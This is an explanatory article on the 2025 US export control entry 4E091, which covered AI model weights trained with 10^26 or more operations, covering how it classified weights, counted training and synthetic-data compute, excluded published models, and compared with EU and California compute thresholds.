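# Export controls on AI model weights defined by training compute

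## How US export control law classifies an item

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology that have both civil and military uses. From January 2025 until November 2026, they listed the unpublished weights of AI models trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations among the items that need an export licence. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, in practice a large computer file. Whether exporting such a file was an offence could therefore have depended on how much computation was used to train the model. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the control, and no prosecution under it has been reported.

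The entry's code was 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and administers the EAR, created it under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018. Under that statute, civil liability does not require intent, but criminal liability requires wilfulness, which roughly means knowing that the conduct is unlawful. In a case about unlicensed weights, both kinds of liability would depend first on whether the item needed a licence to go to that recipient. The EAR set out a sequence of steps for determining this. The sequence in its published form dates from 1996, when the typical controlled item was a machine, a chemical or a set of drawings.

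### From the item to the licence

Under the guide for exporters in BIS's *Part 732*, the first question is jurisdictional: whether the item is "subject to the EAR". The guide then lists five kinds of fact to consider: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The last covers support for weapons proliferation, such as financing a project or forwarding its freight.

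Under BIS's *Part 734*, an item is subject to the EAR if it is in the United States or is of US origin, wherever it now is. A foreign-made item can also be subject to the EAR if controlled US content exceeds a set share of its value, usually 25 per cent for most destinations and 10 per cent for the most restricted ones, or if it falls under a foreign direct product rule, which covers items produced with specified US technology or equipment. The EAR exclude items that another agency controls exclusively, such as arms on the State Department's munitions list, and most published information and software. Even an ordinary office chair in Ohio is subject to the EAR, but being subject to them does not mean that a licence is necessary.

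The exporter next classifies the item by looking for it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an export control classification number (ECCN). An item that fits no entry falls into a residual category called EAR99. Otherwise, the entry lists one or more reasons for control, such as national security, missile technology or anti-terrorism, each corresponding to a column in a table called the Country Chart. If any of those columns has an X in the destination country's row, the export needs a licence unless a licence exception applies.

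BIS's *Part 738* contains a worked example with an imaginary entry, 2A000. An exporter wants to send an item worth $10,000 to Chad. The entry controls the item for national security and anti-terrorism reasons, and Chad has an X in the relevant national security column but none in the anti-terrorism one. One X is enough to require a licence unless an exception applies. The exception for low-value shipments doesn't apply because its limit for this entry is $5,000. The entry also allows an exception called GBS, and the exporter must check whether the sale to Chad meets its conditions.

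Some entries state their own licence requirement instead of relying on the chart. For model weights, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the interim final rule usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for any end user in any destination. The destination still strongly affected whether an exception was available and how favourably BIS would review an application.

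The exporter checks the end user and the end use last, and they matter even for goods that no entry describes. The EAR contain ten general prohibitions. The first three concern listed products. The other seven concern conduct, such as dealing with someone under a denial order, supplying a forbidden end use, or proceeding with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. These seven apply to everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, unless the text provides otherwise, and licence exceptions generally do not override them. If a licence is required and no exception applies, the exporter must apply to BIS and wait for the licence before exporting.

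### Who decides what an item is

Exporters may classify their own products without asking BIS, and they usually do. An exporter who is unsure can submit a formal classification request. BIS describes this as the exporter's right and acknowledges its own duty to provide the classification.

The exporter bears the risk of error. A company that picks the wrong ECCN, or picks none, still needs any licence the right one requires. An official classification determines where an item belongs on the list, but BIS warns that nobody may rely on it as a determination that the item is subject to the EAR.

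This division of labour is reasonable for most entries, because the maker of a product, a buyer or a customs laboratory can test it or look up its specifications. A threshold of training compute (the total number of mathematical operations used to train a model) instead depends on how the file was produced. Two sets of weights of the same size and format could fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and inspecting them may not be enough to tell which is which. The developer presumably has records of the training run, but someone who receives a copy and passes it on may have only the developer's word. This is an inference from the definition rather than a finding from any case, but it is the main reason to consider self-classification when discussing criminal liability.

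### Reading the code 4E091

The first digit of an ECCN gives one of ten categories, from nuclear materials (0) to aerospace and propulsion (9). Category 4 covers computers. The letter gives one of five product groups: A for equipment, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. The remaining digits indicate the type of control, and BIS assigns 000 to 099 to national security. The final digit is a serial number that distinguishes neighbouring entries.

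The code 4E091 denotes technology in the computer category, with a number from the national security range. That range is only a rough guide to the legal basis for a control. The EAR set out the licence requirement for weights in § 742.6, which contains the regional stability controls. The advanced chips used to train AI models are classified under 3A090, as equipment in the electronics category.

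The entry for model weights is in group E, which covers technology, rather than group D, which covers software. Most people would call an AI model software, and BIS itself described AI models as "software programs" in the preamble to the AI Diffusion Rule, which introduced the control. The choice of group E is easier to follow if one separates the program that runs a model from the weights, which are the learned numbers it uses. The program is often public, or at least open to reverse engineering, and BIS made that point in explaining why the weights are the valuable part. The EAR uses "technology" to mean, roughly, the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A table of learned numbers fits that description about as well as it fits the idea of a program, perhaps better.

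The letter has consequences, because the EAR treat technology and compiled software differently when it comes to what counts as an export.

### Exports that cross no border

An export, in the plain sense, is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, including a file sent by email. A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, as when a data centre in Malaysia sells a controlled server to another firm there. Transit stops do not change the destination, so an item sent through Singapore to Vietnam counts as an export to Vietnam.

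BIS's regulations also cover "deemed exports". They treat the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, an engineer in California who shows controlled design data to a visiting colleague from India has exported it to India. A release can happen through conversation, an exchange of documents, or an inspection that reveals the technology. Using a password or other access information to cause a release requires the same authorisation as sending the technology to the recipient.

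The deemed export definition does not cover object code, the compiled form in which a computer runs a program. If BIS had put model weights in group D and treated them as object code, a laboratory could have given a copy to a foreign researcher on its own premises without making a deemed export. BIS instead classified weights as technology, which the definition does cover. This classification alone did not determine how far the 2025 control applied inside American laboratories, because BIS can exempt deemed exports from a particular licence requirement and sometimes does.

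### Training, operations and the figure of 10^26

To make an AI model, developers first design its architecture, the arrangement of calculations that turns an input into an output, and write it as computer code. At this stage the output is little more than noise. Training then feeds the model large quantities of data while an optimisation algorithm checks the results and adjusts the weights, which determine how much particular calculations count. After enough adjustments, the output becomes useful.

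An operation is one elementary calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training runs each piece of data through the weights and uses it to correct them, so the total number of operations grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data. A large model trained on modest data can take as many operations as a smaller one trained on much more, so training compute cannot be determined from the size of the file.

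10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second, about what a leading data-centre chip of the early 2020s could do, would take about 3,200 years to perform that many operations. Ten thousand such chips would take about 116 days if they all ran at full speed, which no real cluster manages. The controls on chips use measures of speed, such as operations per second, while the control on weights used the total number of operations.

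The 10^26 figure came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to make developers report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected the weights and how the models performed in safety tests. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both thresholds applied only until Commerce defined its own technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, one week after the AI Diffusion Rule took effect, but the 10^26 threshold remained in the rule.

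The threshold also took on a different legal effect: crossing it triggered a reporting requirement under the order, but a license requirement for exporting the weights under the EAR, with penalties for exporting without one. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's client briefing, describes it as likely that BIS would raise the threshold over time, but the figure was still 10^26 when the entry was removed.

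### The controls by date

- October 2022: BIS imposed the first controls on advanced computing chips and on the equipment for making them. The stated aim was to keep certain foreign military and intelligence services from developing advanced AI and weapons modelling of their own.
- October 2023: BIS revised the technical parameters for chips and extended the controls to more destinations. It also began to require licences worldwide for chips going to companies with headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.
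- January 2025: The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January and appeared in the Federal Register two days later. It created 4E091 and worldwide licensing for advanced chips, but gave exporters until 15 May to comply with most of it.
- May 2025: On 13 May, two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The account comes from GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. The text itself did not change. After the GAO decision of May 2026 the law firm Pillsbury could still point out that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.
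- November 2026: BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new interim final rule, formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule with effect from 19 November. The repeal removed 4E091 but kept a few of the 2025 provisions on chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

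## How the 2025 rule defined controlled model weights

The heading of entry 4E091 defined the controlled weights in a single line, as "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations.'" Many entries on the Commerce Control List itemise the controlled goods under the heading, but here BIS wrote only that the heading contained the list. Three technical notes explained "parameters" and "operations", and two further notes excluded some models, chiefly those whose weights anyone could download. Anyone classifying a file had to work from these notes, which filled less than a page of the Federal Register.

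### Parameters, operations and the line

BIS defined parameters as any value learned during training, such as network weights and biases. (The model multiplies by weights and adds biases in its calculations.) The definition excludes whatever engineers choose by hand, such as the number of layers, and the program that runs the model. It sets no minimum quantity, so read literally, it would cover a file holding one layer of a large model. It might also cover a small "adapter", a set of extra weights trained to work on top of a large model. BIS gave no example of a partial file, so this is an interpretation of the text, not a known official position.

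The entry does not define "artificial intelligence model" or require the model to have a particular purpose. The preamble is about models that could help someone build weapons or mount cyberattacks, but a model that only forecast the weather would have met the definition if its training had used enough operations.

"Operations" means the mathematical operations used for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from bulk data, and for any later training, such as fine-tuning on a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. Collecting and curating training data does not count, so a developer could exclude the computation it used to remove duplicate web pages from its data. Everything else in the training process counts, "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations".

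In several places the preamble sets the threshold at "more than" 10^26 operations, wording repeated in the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), while the entry sets it at "10^26 or more". The difference matters only for a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations, and nobody measures training compute that precisely. The entry's wording should prevail anyway, because the entry amended the regulations. Perkins Coie put the threshold at roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models of January 2025 and concluded that the control would not affect existing models. BIS intended this because weights below the threshold were already stored around the world and foreign suppliers had comparable models.

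### Estimating the number

Developers rarely count operations one by one. They usually multiply three numbers, and BIS derived the formula in its second note from a toy network with a single layer. If the layer has I inputs and O outputs, it has N = I × O weights. Passing one piece of data forward through the layer takes N multiplications, each followed by an addition, so 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the weights, takes twice as many, 4N. Each piece of data therefore costs 6N operations, and training on D pieces costs:

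operations = 6 × N × D

For a language model, D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that developers split text into. Some large models use only a fraction of their weights to process each token, so for those models N must be the number of weights used per token, called active parameters. BIS did not discuss such models, but the adjustment follows from counting operations rather than weights.

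For a model with 10^12 active parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. If the developer then spends another 1.5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring process rewards the better attempts, the total rises to 1.05 × 10^26 and the weights are controlled. The notes do not mention reinforcement learning by name, but "any subsequent training" plainly includes it.

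The rule made no allowance for small additions of compute. A closed-weight model at 9.95 × 10^25 operations would have crossed the threshold with fine-tuning worth just over 0.5 per cent of its earlier training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. The reinforcement learning in the example is about 17 per cent and would count under either rule. If it had been 1.2 × 10^25, or 13 per cent, the model's total would have been 1.02 × 10^26 by BIS's method and 9 × 10^25 by the paper's. The proposal is meant to spare small organisations, few of which could afford fine-tuning on that scale. If a run of 10^26 operations costs about $100 million, fine-tuning at 15 per cent of that costs $15 million.

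*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) doubts that fine-tuning compute is worth measuring, because it is usually small and because many downstream developers fine-tune the same model. It mentions one exception, a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pre-training. The second reason is weaker for closed weights, which few outsiders can retrain. Even so, a company that made customised versions of a model near the compute threshold would have needed to keep a running total for each version.

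### Data written by another model

Developers often train a model partly on synthetic data, which is text or other material produced by another model. Without a rule covering this, a developer could use most of its computation to train a large "teacher" model, use it to generate training data, and then export a "student" model whose own training took relatively little computation. BIS addressed this problem in its third and longest note.

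If more than 10 per cent of the student model's training operations involve unpublished data from a single teacher model, the developer must add the operations the teacher used to generate that data to the student's total. If the teacher's weights are unpublished too, the developer must also add the operations used to train the teacher.

Suppose the student has 10^12 active parameters and trains on 10^13 tokens, which takes 6 × 10^25 operations. A closed-weight teacher of the same size and training wrote 2 × 10^12 of those tokens, a fifth of the total, and the student's developer did not publish them. Writing a token takes roughly one forward pass, or 2N operations, so the teacher spent about 4 × 10^24 on writing. The student's count is then:

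6 × 10^25 + 4 × 10^24 + 6 × 10^25 = 1.24 × 10^26

The student model is controlled, even though neither model's own training compute came near the threshold. If the teacher had open weights, the count would be 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If the closed teacher had supplied 9 per cent of the training data, the count would be 6 × 10^25, so a small change in the teacher's share of the data around the 10 per cent mark could double the total.

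BIS anticipated some ways around the test. Different checkpoints (copies saved during training) and fine-tuned variants of a teacher count as one model. If several closed teachers generated the data, only the largest teacher's training compute counts. The developer counts each operation only once, so if two teachers learned from the same older model, the developer adds that model's training compute once.

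Developers often generate many answers and train on the best few, and the note also does not make clear whether the discarded answers count. Generating data counts but curating it does not, and the boundary between them is unclear. For example, a model that rewrites a messy web page as clean prose is arguably doing both.

The entry does not use the word "distillation", which means training a student model to imitate a teacher model, and it is also unclear whether the note covers every form of it. In the simplest form, the teacher writes text and the student learns from it, so the note clearly applies. In another form, both models read text that people wrote, and the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word. The note seems to apply here too, because those probabilities are unpublished output from a model, but a developer could argue that the training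 data was the human text.

The gap matters because distillation can leave a great deal of computation uncounted. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn of a "distillation loophole" and give the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 as an example. Its developer produced it partly by distilling a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, but the widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out R1's training. BIS's third note closed most of this loophole, but not for teachers that supplied a tenth of the data or less, or for teachers with published weights. Casper and colleagues would also exempt open models, but they suggest an exception for those the same developer released shortly before, say within six months, so that developers can't publish a half-finished component just to remove it from the count.

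### Where the notes run out

The heading partly addresses abandoned runs. If a developer abandons a run and restarts from random numbers, the first run contributed nothing to the final weights, and it is hard to see how the final model was "trained utilizing" those operations. A partial restart is less clear. When training goes wrong, engineers may resume from a checkpoint saved a week earlier. The discarded week was pre-training in the ordinary sense, but it did not affect the final weights. Casper and colleagues would count discarded branches because excluding them gives developers room to lower their totals, but BIS's text supports either answer.

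Counting recomputed activations can push a training run over the threshold. Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, which a chip normally holds in memory until the backward pass needs them. To save memory, a developer can discard them and calculate them again. Recomputing all of them adds a second forward pass, which raises the number of operations per token from 6N to 8N, so the run of 9 × 10^25 operations in the first example would take 1.2 × 10^26. The better reading of the phrase about "implementation and hardware limitations" seems to be that the repeated operations don't count, since a machine with more memory would not need them. But the phrase could also mean that a developer must count every operation, however it chose to implement the training, and Casper and colleagues argue for counting recomputation on policy grounds.

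Developers can train with shorter numbers, such as 8-bit instead of 16-bit, which makes each operation faster but less precise. Total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of chip speed, adjusts for bit length. The entry for weights does not, so an 8-bit multiplication counts the same as a 16-bit one.

Merging is one of the areas where the text is least clear. A developer can average the weights of two models to make a third, with no further training. Suppose a base model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, and the developer fine-tunes two versions of it, using 1.5 × 10^25 operations on each. Each version has a total of 9.5 × 10^25 and is uncontrolled. The total for the average of the two is 1.1 × 10^26 if the base is counted once. It is unclear whether the merged model was "trained utilizing" all of these operations, since its weights depend on all of them but nobody trained it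 as such. It is also unclear whether the base should be counted only once, because the rule against double counting appears only in the note on synthetic data.

The last case is a quantized copy, in which the developer has rounded each weight to a shorter number so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. A 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model takes up about a quarter of the space. Under BIS's foreign direct product rule for weights, a foreign-made 4E091 item includes one modified by fine-tuning, quantization or other techniques. The entry itself has no equivalent sentence for weights made in the United States. A defendant could argue that a rounded number is not a value "learned during training", but this argument looks weak, because rounding does not undo the training and accepting the argument would let anyone escape the control with a few hours of routine processing.

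### How the European Union and California count

Two other laws use training compute as a threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part) has "high-impact capabilities", and gives its provider extra duties to assess and reduce risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count these operations. The guidelines do not bind companies, but they set out the interpretation the Commission will use in enforcement. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) (SB 53) requires developers of "frontier models" to publish safety information and report serious incidents.

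| Question | BIS, entry 4E091 | European Commission | State of California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the line? | 10^26 or more | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 |
| Does later training count? | Yes | Yes | Yes, including reinforcement learning by name |
| Does generating synthetic data count? | Above 10 per cent, if the data is unpublished | Yes, with discarded samples, unless the data is public | Not addressed |
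| Does training the teacher count? | Above 10 per cent, if data and weights are unpublished | No | Not addressed |
| What about merged models? | Not addressed | Add the training of the models combined | Not addressed |
| Do recomputed activations count? | Probably not | No | Not addressed |
| Does numerical precision matter? | No adjustment | No, all operations count equally | Integer and floating-point operations both count |
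| What margin of error is allowed? | None stated | 30 per cent | None stated |

The rules differ most on whether to count the compute used to train teacher models. An earlier draft of the EU guidelines counted it, according to Casper and colleagues, but the final version lets providers leave out the training of any parent model used in distillation. The student model in the synthetic data example would therefore have 1.24 × 10^26 operations under 4E091 and about 6.4 × 10^25 under the EU guidelines, or somewhat more if the developer had discarded samples. Under California's SB 53 the count would probably be 6 × 10^25, because the law includes the original training run and the developer's later modifications but has no provision on where the data came from.

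The European Commission can accept a rough count because less depends on it. Crossing 10^25 operations creates a presumption, which a provider may try to rebut with benchmark results and other evidence of what the model can do. The guidelines also require generality, so a chess or weather model with no wider abilities is not covered, however much compute it used. Providers may use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30 per cent, provided they document their assumptions, and they report the result to two significant figures.

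Under the rule, a model's weights were either controlled or not, depending partly on whether training compute exceeded 10^26 operations. With the EU's 30% tolerance, an estimate of 9 × 10^25 could mean a true figure anywhere from 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26, a range that includes the threshold. A developer whose estimate was accurate enough for the EU might therefore still not have known whether it needed a US export licence.

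The European and Californian duties also fall on the company training the model. The European Commission expects a provider to estimate its compute before the main training run begins, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. In California, a company can become a "frontier developer" once it starts training a model on which it intends to use enough computing power to cross the state's threshold. These companies can consult their own training plans and logs. The export control applied to the weights file, so anyone who sent the file on could need a licence, even without access to those records.

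### A fact about history

Someone who holds a set of weights can count the parameters, see the numerical format and, with suitable software, run and test the model. They cannot determine D, the amount of training data, from any of this, so they cannot complete the formula.

The European Commission's worked examples include a smaller model that took more compute to train than a larger one. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, used about 7.5 × 10^22 operations, while one with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, used about 1.3 × 10^23.

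A training run can cross the threshold partway through. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^12 active parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens and saves a checkpoint every hour. The run crosses the threshold after about 1.67 × 10^13 tokens. The checkpoints saved just before and just after that point would give almost the same answers, but only the later one meets the definition.

Export law already depended in some respects on an item's history, such as whether it was of US origin or made with US equipment. But those facts mostly decide whether the EAR apply at all, and the invoices and certificates of ordinary trade record them. Under 4E091, a model's history determined the classification itself, and the weight file need not contain any record of that history. Copying or compressing the file, or deleting half the weights, would not change how much compute was used to train the model.

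The third technical note also made the classification of one model depend on the training of another. A developer that buys synthetic data from a rival's closed model may not know how many operations were used to train that model. Casper and colleagues recognise this problem and would let developers make reasonable estimates from context and the market price of computing. The entry has no provision for estimates, so a developer with complete records of its own training could still have been unable to classify its model.

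Proof would therefore have to come from records, mostly the developer's. The best evidence would probably be the model's configuration and a log of the tokens it processed. Planning documents might also help. BIS noted in the preamble that developers fix a "compute budget", a set number of operations, before training starts, but the actual run may have used fewer or more operations than budgeted.

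Casper and colleagues recommend that regulators require an itemised report that auditors can check, with a calculation for each stage of development and a justification for anything left out. The 2025 rule did not require one. BIS added three new licence exceptions to the EAR's list of records to keep, but did not add a record of training operations. In annual reviews due from 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

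An investigator without the developer's logs might seek records from the company that supplied the computers. The European Commission accepts a hardware-based estimate that multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they actually achieved. A cloud company's bills could show the first two, and the chip maker's specifications the third, but utilisation depends on how well the developer's software ran. For example, a bill might show 50 million hours on H100 chips, a common type for training. At the peak of 989 trillion operations a second that the Commission uses in its examples, the same bill would be consistent with about 8.9 × 10^25 operations at 50 per cent utilisation or just over 10^26 at 57 per cent.

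## The exclusions for published and less capable models

BIS attached two notes to 4E091 that excluded some model weights even when the training run reached 10^26 operations. Note 1 covered weights that anyone could download, along with models built from them. Note 2 covered closed models that BIS thought nobody would have a reason to steal. An exporter relying on either note had to know more than its own operation count, because both notes could depend on what other developers had published.

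### Published weights and models built from them

In the first sentence of Note 1, BIS confirmed that the EAR's general rule on published material applies to model weights. Under § 734.7, technology or software counts as "published", and so falls outside the regulations, once it is available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Posting it on an open website is enough. Some open-weight licences bar certain uses or companies, and BIS did not explain in the note whether such terms count as restrictions on dissemination.

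The second sentence was new. A company that downloads an open model, trains it further and keeps the result to itself holds weights that nobody has published, so the general rule does not help it. BIS recognised that users may need to fine-tune open models for beneficial purposes. It therefore excluded any model derived from published weights unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of a figure taken from Note 2, whichever was higher. Call the Note 2 figure R. It is roughly the number of operations needed to match the best published model, and the allowance for further training is:

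allowance = the larger of 2.5 × 10^25 and R ÷ 4

The two amounts are equal when R is 10^26. Suppose a company starts from a published model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. A quarter of R is then 2 × 10^25, which is less than the fixed amount of 2.5 × 10^25, so the fixed amount applies. If the company adds 2.2 × 10^25 operations, the total of 1.02 × 10^26 is over the threshold, but 4E091 does not cover the resulting model because the addition is within the allowance. If the company adds 3 × 10^25 operations, 4E091 does cover it.

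Suppose R is 2 × 10^26 operations and the company starts from a published model trained with that much compute. The allowance rises to 5 × 10^25 operations. The new model stays outside the entry if the company adds 4 × 10^25 operations, but falls within it if the company adds 6 × 10^25.

Exceeding the allowance mattered only if the total also reached 10^26 operations. A company that put 4 × 10^25 operations into a published model trained with 3 × 10^25 would have gone well past the allowance, but the resulting model would still have been uncontrolled. Ordinary fine-tuning would not have come close to the allowance. At a rough price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, using up the fixed allowance alone would have cost about $25 million.

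In the preamble, BIS gave the fixed amount as 2 × 10^25 instead. The company in the example, which added 2.2 × 10^25 operations, would have needed a licence under that figure but not under the entry's. The entry should prevail here, as it should on the wording of the threshold. Its figure also makes more sense, because Note 2 only begins to exclude anything at 10^26, whereas the preamble's figure is a quarter of R when R is 8 × 10^25. The preamble's figure may be left over from an earlier draft, but that is a guess.

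It is also unclear what the 25 per cent in Note 1 is a percentage of. Note 1 refers to the training operations "defined in Note 2", but the entry has two notes with that number, the exclusion for less capable models and the technical note that defines "operations". A reader who followed the reference to the technical note might take 25 per cent of the published model's own training instead of 25 per cent of R. BIS probably meant the exclusion, since the preamble uses "Note 2" for it in the same paragraph.

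### A capability test inside a compute definition

Under Note 2, the entry did not cover a closed model trained with fewer than R operations. BIS defined R as the number of operations that the most efficient published training methods would need to produce a model as capable as the most advanced published one "according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. BIS reasoned that anyone planning to misuse an advanced model could download the best open one, and so would have no incentive to divert a weaker closed model.

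Calculating R requires ranking the published models by capability and then estimating how few operations would reproduce the top model's score. The ranking depends on the benchmarks, and the entry does not name any or explain how to combine them. An open model might lead on programming tests and trail on biology, so the choice of tests could determine which model R is based on. The second step is harder. Nobody is going to spend a hundred million dollars retraining a rival's model to find the minimum number of operations, so the estimate has to be extrapolated from smaller training runs.

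The preamble and the entry differ on who decides whether a closed model falls below the line. According to the preamble, the decision would be made by the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, then a body within the Commerce Department that tested advanced models. The entry lets the exporter classify its own model by relying on guidance from BIS, or on technical opinions from those two bodies "should such opinions have been published". Otherwise the exporter could send BIS a classification request. Read strictly, the entry did not let an exporter choose its own basket of benchmarks, so one with no guidance or opinion to rely on could only send the request.

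The entry is clearer about the word "needed". R is an estimate of the operations required to match the published model using the best published method, not a count of the operations its developer actually used. Computation that the developer wasted therefore does not raise R. A developer with an unusually efficient secret method might have used fewer operations than R.

Improvements in published training methods would, by themselves, lower R year after year and bring previously excluded models back under control. To prevent this, BIS added that the number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". If R is 2 × 10^26 in January and a new technique halves the computation needed for training in June, R stays at 2 × 10^26. The answer is less clear if, in December, someone publishes a better model that the new technique could match with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. R could fall to 1.5 × 10^26,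 since a different model now sets it, or it could stay at 2 × 10^26. The second reading fits BIS's stated aim of providing certainty, and it also avoids the odd result that a stronger open model would tighten the controls on closed ones.

Note 2 had no effect while R was at or below 10^26, because any closed model trained with fewer than R operations would also fall below 10^26, and the entry's heading already excluded such models. This was the case when the rule took effect, since BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

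| Value of R | Further training allowed on published weights | Closed models that Note 2 excludes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | None that the heading covers |
| 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | None that the heading covers |
| 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | From 10^26 up to 2 × 10^26 |
| 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 | From 10^26 up to 4 × 10^26 |

The capability test applied only to the published model. Exporters compared the resulting figure, R, with their own model's operation count and never had to test their own model. If R were 1.5 × 10^26, Note 2 would exclude a closed model that a very efficient developer trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, even if it beat every open model on every benchmark. The weights of a model trained inefficiently with 1.8 × 10^26 operations would need a licence, even if it performed worse than the best open model. The preamble describes the exclusion as covering closed models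 that are "less powerful" than the most powerful open-weight model, which would reverse both results. How often a model trained with more compute is less capable is an empirical question, but the entry's text has no provision for correcting such cases.

### Applying Note 2 in 2026

Open-weight models improved a great deal while the entry was in the regulations. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026 and released as downloadable files on 27 July. Independent measures placed it within one generation of the leading American models. No estimate of its training compute appears to have been published, so it is uncertain whether K3 raised R above 10^26.

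Figures for older models give a rough sense of how far K3 might be from 10^26 operations. Meta put the training of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of 2024, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Moonshot reported 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens for Kimi K2, its 2025 model, which gives about 3 × 10^24 operations under the 6ND formula. That estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, so the true total was somewhat higher. To reach 10^26, K3 would have needed more than thirty times as much computation as K2, which is a big but not impossible jump for one generation. Even an exact count for K3 would not determine R, which depends on the published method that can match the model with the least computation.

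If R did pass 10^26 on 27 July, the controls on American exporters would have changed abruptly. Suppose a laboratory had a closed model trained on 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and that matching K3 would take 2 × 10^26. Sending the weights to a partner abroad on 26 July would have fallen under 4E091. Sending them on 28 July would not, because a company in China had published K3's weights in the meantime. Nothing in Note 2 suggests that the change would excuse the earlier export. A prosecutor would therefore have had to prove what R was on the day of the export, without an official figure unless one of the agencies had published it. The government had stopped enforcing the rule by then, so nobody had to make this calculation in practice.

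### BIS's reasons, and leaving the control by publishing

BIS excluded open weights from the controls partly because of the state of the market in January 2025. No known open-weight model had crossed the threshold, and the agencies judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had less computing power and partly because closed developers kept their algorithmic advances to themselves. BIS also cited the benefits of open weights. Small research groups use them to study safety and build defences against AI-enabled attacks, and small firms use them for specialised products such as translation software. Governments and independent researchers can also examine an open model for risks, whereas a closed model's weights can be used directly only by the developer, those who negotiate access with it, and anyone who steals them.

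BIS found that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and promised to keep watching. If K3 was as close to the American frontier as Sharma reports, the premise that open models were weak had become less sound by mid-2026. BIS's conclusion that the benefits outweighed the risks depended on that premise, even though the benefits themselves did not.

An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, offers the intense backlash against SB 1047 as a further explanation, one that BIS did not give. SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of very large models. The article opposes export controls on open models because it considers them porous and likely to damage American innovation and influence. It argues that developers should choose how to release each model based on that model's risks.

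One objection to the exclusion for published models is that a developer could avoid the control by publishing its model's weights. BIS justified strict licensing by the danger of a single leak, since a terrorist group that obtained one copy might keep the model's capabilities permanently. Yet a company that could not get a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could lawfully have put them on a public website, where anyone, including that customer, could download them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* makes a related criticism of the exclusion, arguing that it confined the controls to a narrow class of models and left out most open development.

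The objection is not very strong as a prediction about ordinary companies. A laboratory that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a closed model would destroy most of the model's commercial value by publishing it to win one export sale. The objection applies more to people who do not depend on secrecy, such as an employee who believes the model should be public. Note 1 does not specify who must publish the weights or whether they need the right to do so, so stolen weights arguably fell outside the entry once they were freely available. The theft, and any private transfer before the release, would be separate matters.

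Partial publication would have been more tempting. A developer could have trained a base model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, published it, and then used another 2.5 × 10^25 for private fine-tuning. Note 1 would have excluded the improved version, even though it was closed and might have been much more useful than the base. Publishing the base could also have raised R, and with it the allowance. Casper and colleagues suggested an exception for a developer's own recent releases, which would have limited this strategy, but BIS did not include one.

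### Whether weights are speech

The exclusion for published material also has a constitutional basis. A June 2026 essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog compares § 734.7 with the exception for "informational materials" in American sanctions law, and argues that both codify the value the First Amendment places on free access to information. The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which require a speaker to get permission before publishing. Requiring an export licence to post something online looks a lot like a prior restraint.

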